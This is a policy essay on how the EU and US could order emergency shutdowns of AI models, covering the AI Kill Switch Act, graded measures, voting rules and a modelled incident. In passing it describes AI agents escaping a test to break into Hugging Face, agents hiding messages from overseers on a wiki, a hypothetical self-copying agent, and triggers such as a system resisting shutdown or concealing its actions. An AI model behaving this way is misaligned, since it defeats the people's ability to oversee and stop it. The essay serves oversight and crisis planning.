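In June 2026 the American government took about a day to switch off two AI models, but it had no agreed test for doing so or for ending the ban. The EU has more detailed rules but hasn't yet shown that it can give such an order quickly. A federation would want to act as quickly as the US did and to give its member governments a way to stop a mistake. Researchers and members of Congress proposed parts of such a power in 2026, though none designed it for a union of 27 governments.

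### A lead authority for each type of crisis

In an AI-caused blackout, several EU bodies would have grounds to take charge, and officials could lose hours working out which one should. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive steps. Governments would pick a lead institution for each class of crisis beforehand and, where possible, name the office within it. They would also check which developers, cloud companies and foreign regulators they could rely on for help.

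The recommendation draws on their pilot study. They defined a government capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a deployed model, and rated 13 capabilities against four kinds of scenario: loss of control over an AI system, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power. In 62% of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the response needed the capability and a competent government couldn't improvise it. The share was 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do more of the work. At least one loss-of-control scenario needed 12 of the 13 capabilities and had no substitute for any of them, so a government that lacked one might fail even with the other 11.

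Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule the team tried. But when the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. Naming a leader therefore seems useful in most crises but rarely decisive. The team did the rating itself, without an outside panel, and calls the numbers illustrative.

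Crises don't always stay within one class. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a cyberattack that disables a research laboratory's biosafety procedures. The pilot also supports this, since the number of indispensable capabilities varied as much within each class as between classes. A list of leaders therefore needs a rule for incidents that fit two classes or none. The simplest rule is that the body that receives the first report leads until it formally hands over. This would sometimes put the wrong body in charge for a day, but that is better than having each body wait for the other, as happened in Switzerland in 2020.

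Chatham House would give the leading technical role to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, because they already have agreements with the developers. It accepts that politicians would have to settle rivalries with existing agencies and find the money. The nearest equivalent in the EU is the AI Office, which would depend on companies for early warnings. Companies may be less candid with it because it can also fine them.

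### Triggers that create a duty to act

Because a named leader can still hesitate, Chatham House wants emergency powers that switch on automatically when an event meets preset conditions. The authority could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system and alert other countries.

Mengesha would also ask companies to commit in advance. A public authority would run a *Scenario Response Registry*, a library of possible crises chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run exercises. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when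 their own trigger was met.

The argument for the registry rests partly on experiments about climate change. When players knew that a catastrophe lay beyond some threshold, but not where the threshold was, they stopped contributing enough to avoid the catastrophe, even though they all wanted to. Mengesha thinks AI developers and governments are in the same position, because each doubts that the others will act. The registry couldn't locate the threshold, but it would show everyone what the others intended to do.

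Mengesha acknowledges that a company might file a plan it had no intention of following. He also acknowledges that badly set triggers can produce too many false alarms, which make people ignore the system and press for looser standards, or miss real problems, which lets harm build up. He replies that institutions need practice, so an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later. That is a good argument for filing plans and running exercises, but a weaker one for the bond, which would give a company a reason not to notice that it had reached its own trigger.

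The most detailed legal trigger is in U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a "covered incident". That means one of four things:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
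- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from the people monitoring it;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The last item could cover much ordinary misbehaviour by AI agents. But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would surely rely on that phrase.

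As drafted, the bill probably wouldn't have covered the June jailbreak either, even though both events support the case for it. The Secretary must find that an incident *has occurred*, and nobody had reported one. The bill also covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and Fable 5 was three days old. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update this definition every year, and it could include new models by interpreting "technology" as a whole family of models.

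The power is also discretionary, because the Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to. A better trigger for a federation might require the lead authority to decide within, say, 24 hours, and to record its reasons if it does nothing. That would address hesitation without letting a faulty sensor shut down a hospital's software. Fully automatic cut-offs make sense only where stopping does little harm and is easy to reverse.

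### Measures between monitoring and withdrawal

In June the American government either had to tolerate a jailbreak or remove two models from the whole world. Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes four steps instead:

1. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer fixes the flaw and monitors use.
2. If a model gives moderate help to people who misuse it, the developer limits access and keeps fuller logs.
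3. If a model has a dangerous ability and people can get around its safeguards, the government imposes temporary restrictions until the developer improves them.
4. For an acute threat to national security, the government issues an emergency order and starts a classified review.

The Kill Switch Act allows a similar range of measures. The department could have companies build in ways to slow a model's responses, cut its computing power, disable a single ability or move users to an earlier version. According to Zhang and colleagues, Chinese guidelines from 2025 also sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

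With graded measures, officials could have started in June by restricting a few kinds of request while they checked whether Anthropic or the government was right about Amazon's jailbreak. The two would still have disagreed, since the jailbreak belonged on the first step by Anthropic's account of the evidence and on the third or fourth by the government's, but a mistake would have done much less harm.

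Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports the bill and argued in a statement from the group that nobody should deploy an advanced model without a reliable off switch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another supporter, told Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that no existing law guarantees that companies can stop their own systems. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued more broadly to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in remarks recorded on openparliament.ca, that governments should now build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict AI development, whether or not they ever have the political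 will to use them.

Opponents fear the switch itself. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency designed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen in. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The comparison is only partly fair, because the chip gave the government its own access, while under the bill the company keeps the controls and the government sends it an order. Developers can already turn off models that run on their own servers, as Anthropic did in under five hours.

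TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security firm and supports the law in principle, gave Computer Weekly a more persuasive version of this worry, saying that a criminal could steal access to the switch, fake a government order or hold the switch for ransom. Companies would therefore need a strong way to check where an order came from. A federation with 27 national authorities would need one common method for authenticating orders. Marlin also pointed out that stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has already planted in other people's networks, and that no American order can reach open or foreign copies.

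CyberScoop adds that a mandatory American switch would increase European fears of losing access to American technology. Those fears are reasonable, because the bill would require a company to notify its users of an order but wouldn't require the department to warn allied governments.

### A temporary order by one body

Even with graded measures, a federation must decide who may impose them before the member governments have agreed. The fastest option is to let one body act for a short time, subject to a later decision by the governments. Italy's data protection authority already works this way on a small scale, with its own board confirming urgent orders.

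Rasser proposes a version for the United States. An independent agency would have 72 hours to review a credible and acute threat. It could then impose a temporary measure, have outside experts validate the evidence, and publish a written finding within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the measure would lapse.

Rasser argues that a 72-hour review is feasible, even though developers spend months testing their own models, because the agency would be checking one specific claim against what it already knew. That depends on the other half of his proposal, a compulsory 30-day review before release, which would give the agency baseline results for every advanced model. Without the earlier review, 72 hours is probably too short to do more than repeat the test that raised the alarm, though even that would have been useful in June.

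In the EU, the order would have to go to the member governments as well as the experts. Either it would lapse unless a qualified majority confirmed it within, say, seven days, or it would stand unless a qualified majority rejected it. When most governments support the order, it almost always survives under either rule. When they are evenly split, it survives nearly twice as often under the second rule, which works like reverse majority voting.

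The choice therefore matters mainly when governments really disagree, and the better rule depends on which mistake is worse. For a chatbot that millions of people use, the order should probably lapse, because a false alarm then ends by itself. For an agent that is still copying itself, letting the order stand is safer, because officials who lift it too early can't easily regain control. Lawmakers could write both rules into one power, linked to the steps of the ladder.

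Confirmation may also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Once a system is off, a minister who votes to turn it back on will get the blame if something goes wrong, so governments may confirm almost any shutdown order. Requiring a technical finding before the vote would help, provided it comes from a body independent of the one that issued the order.

Someone also has to draft the order, and Chatham House recommends doing that in advance. Its example is the American-led proposal to cut back HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases. The proposal was ready years before countries had the political will to adopt it in 2016. A draft for AI emergencies would set the legal basis, the definitions and the method of enforcement, and leave officials to fill in the AI system, the measure and the date. Governments can often agree on such a text more easily before a crisis, when they don't know whose companies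 it will affect.

### National orders that bind the neighbours

A national authority could act before the EU does, because it may see an attack days before anyone else. Its orders normally apply only in its own country, though. The AI Act lets one country's ban be extended to the others, but that can take months.

A faster version would require each member state to enforce the others' emergency orders for a few days. The EU adopted similar rules for criminal cases in 2023, which let prosecutors in one country order a service provider in another to hand over electronic evidence, within eight hours in an emergency. Under a comparable rule for AI, the Dutch authority could order an Irish cloud company to suspend an account running a harmful agent, and the Irish authorities could object afterwards.

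The danger is that the most nervous government would make policy for everyone. Suppose an event looks alarming but is harmless, and each of the 27 authorities independently has a 5% chance of wrongly ordering a shutdown. If a single order binds the whole EU, the chance of a needless shutdown is

1 − 0.95^27 ≈ 0.75

The chance falls to about 39% if two authorities have to agree and to about 15% if three do. The delay would be small. If every authority would eventually agree and each took a day on average, the third signature would arrive in under three hours. In practice, extra signatures would lower the chance by less, because authorities often rely on the same report.

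Co-signatures would also make abuse harder, because a government in a dispute with a company, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic, would need to persuade two others to sign. It also seems sensible to limit the power to suspending accounts and servers, and to leave withdrawals of whole models to the AI Office.

American politicians disagree about whether states should be allowed to set stricter AI rules than the federal government. The Kill Switch Act gives the states no part in an emergency order. Lieu told interviewers that he would reject a law that made federal standards a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, would bar states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline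 that would instead keep stricter state laws, but the bill's text hasn't changed yet.

### Expiry dates, reasons and courts

Critics of emergency politics worry most about powers that outlive the emergency, and nothing in the Kill Switch Act makes an order expire, although the department would have to report each one to Congress. A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. The department then has five days to reply, and if it doesn't, the request is denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the court has no deadline to rule. Defying an order can bring fines of up to $20 million a day.

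So the department would judge complaints about its own orders, and could keep an order in place by not answering. This seems easy to improve by treating silence as lifting the order, which would put the burden on the government, as Rasser wants. Under his proposal, no restriction would last without an independently validated finding and a written decision.

His 30-day limit, however, is too long to have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 18 days. The 72-hour review might have shortened it, because a quick check would have shown that other models could find the same flaws.

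Attackers who know when an emergency order expires can wait until then to act. Officials can also defeat the purpose of an expiry date by renewing the order on new grounds, as five Schengen countries did with their border checks. A renewal should therefore need fresh evidence and a vote by the governments, even if the first order needed neither.

Written reasons are a problem when the evidence is secret, because explaining a jailbreak could teach people how to do it. Rasser proposes a public finding alongside a classified one. Chatham House also wants parliamentary scrutiny, limits set by courts and strict transparency. A short public statement could at least name the system, the kind of danger, the evidence officials checked and the condition for ending the order. Anthropic received almost none of this information in June.

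These safeguards won't satisfy people who think the power shouldn't exist. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that lawmakers haven't settled who would order a shutdown, what it would cover or when it would be justified. The article also cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, so politicians may find it easier to create such a power than to limit it. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants the bill passed before then. It was still in committee in late November.

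### One incident under three designs

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's service and copies itself onto rented servers in several member states. It then breaks into other organisations, and the number of victims doubles every three days. Suppose also that the EU has adopted a law that lets it order cloud companies to stop the copies, a power it doesn't clearly have today. The three designs differ only in who must agree to the order.

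The other assumptions are the same for all three. The developer notices after two days (OpenAI took eight to notice the break-in at Hugging Face) and reports within 24 hours, which is California's limit for imminent danger. The lead authority spends a day checking the report and filling in a ready-made draft. Issuing the order takes six hours, and finding and stopping the copies takes another day.

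The voting times come from the same waiting-time model as before, except that governments answer three times as fast because of the emergency. In the model, every government eventually agrees, and each takes a day on average to answer, independently of the others. Under unanimity, the last answer arrives after about 93 hours. A qualified majority, including the population threshold, takes about 25 hours. In the third design, the head of the lead authority decides in six hours and the governments vote afterwards.

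| Stage | Unanimous consent | Majority vote | Temporary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Reporting | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Checking and drafting | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Deciding | 93 hours | 25 hours | 6 hours |
| Issuing the order | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Carrying it out | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Total** | **9.1 days** | **6.3 days** | **5.5 days** |
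| Growth in harm | 8-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Growth if the report comes a week late | 41-fold | 22-fold | 18-fold |

Moving from unanimity to majority voting roughly halves the final harm. Moving from majority voting to a temporary order cuts it by only another sixth. A late report outweighs both changes, because the fastest design with a report a week late leads to more than twice as much harm as the slowest design with a report on time.

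The temporary order is more useful if governments are slow. If each took three days to answer instead of one, harm would grow 50-fold under unanimity and 7-fold under majority voting, but still only 3.6-fold with the temporary order. The order is also more useful if a government refuses. The Council needed 30 days to agree the Russian oil embargo, and a decision that slow would allow more than 11 doublings here, so the agent would probably run out of targets before ministers finished. If harm doubled daily, none of the designs would be good enough. Even with one-day answers, harm would grow about 560-fold under unanimity, 78-fold under majority voting and 45-fold with the temporary order.

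The table leaves out two advantages of unanimity. Governments that have all agreed are more likely to carry out the order, while an outvoted one might leave copies running on its territory. Slow consent also leaves time to discover a mistake. If a full technical review proved the alarm false 72 hours after the report, cloud companies would have been shutting down customers' servers for a day and a half under the temporary order, and for 17 hours under majority voting. Under unanimity, ministers would still be talking and no servers would have been shut down.

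The confirming vote would add almost no delay. If governments received the draft when the lead authority did, a majority would be ready to vote about 19 hours after the temporary decision, before the companies had finished carrying it out. Seven days would be ample time to confirm it unless governments were badly divided.

### Access to models and practice

No voting rule would recover the week lost in the example. A developer may not have noticed the problem or may not think it has to report one, so the authorities need their own ways to detect problems.

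The most direct power is to test models before and after release. CAISI, the American evaluator, has completed more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But Rasser notes that it has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, and that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year. Many people in AI safety also distrust CAISI as a regulator because the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser would give the new agency's leaders fixed terms, protect its budget, and fund it from taxes instead of industry fees.

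The EU's 27 member states couldn't each afford this, and developers would resist 27 separate tests. Rasser proposes that allied countries recognise each other's security evaluations, beginning with the ten governments whose institutes already work together. Inside the EU, the AI Office could test a model once for everyone, with national experts present so that their governments would trust the result in an emergency. But a secure connection to every advanced model would be an extremely attractive target for spies, so evaluators may have to work on the developers' premises.

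Chatham House suggests that outsiders monitor AI systems' behavior through their public interfaces to find problems that developers miss, much as financial regulators watch markets for odd trades. This would catch only some problems. When agents passed messages to each other on an abandoned wiki, the messages didn't appear in any public interface to the model, and outsiders found them by looking at the wiki. Chatham House also recommends direct lines between decision-makers, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and rapid-response teams from allied institutes, which could help a country whose own specialists were overwhelmed.

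Joint exercises would show whether these arrangements worked. Mengesha and colleagues warn that poorly chosen scenarios can mislead. Twelve of the 15 American national planning scenarios from the 2000s concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that agencies built. Britain put an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register for years and was then unprepared for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. An AI exercise in which the developer reports promptly and correctly would have the same weakness. A more useful exercise would start on a Saturday night with a call from an outside researcher, give the developer reasons to deny the problem, and time every handover until a cloud company in another country switched off a test server.
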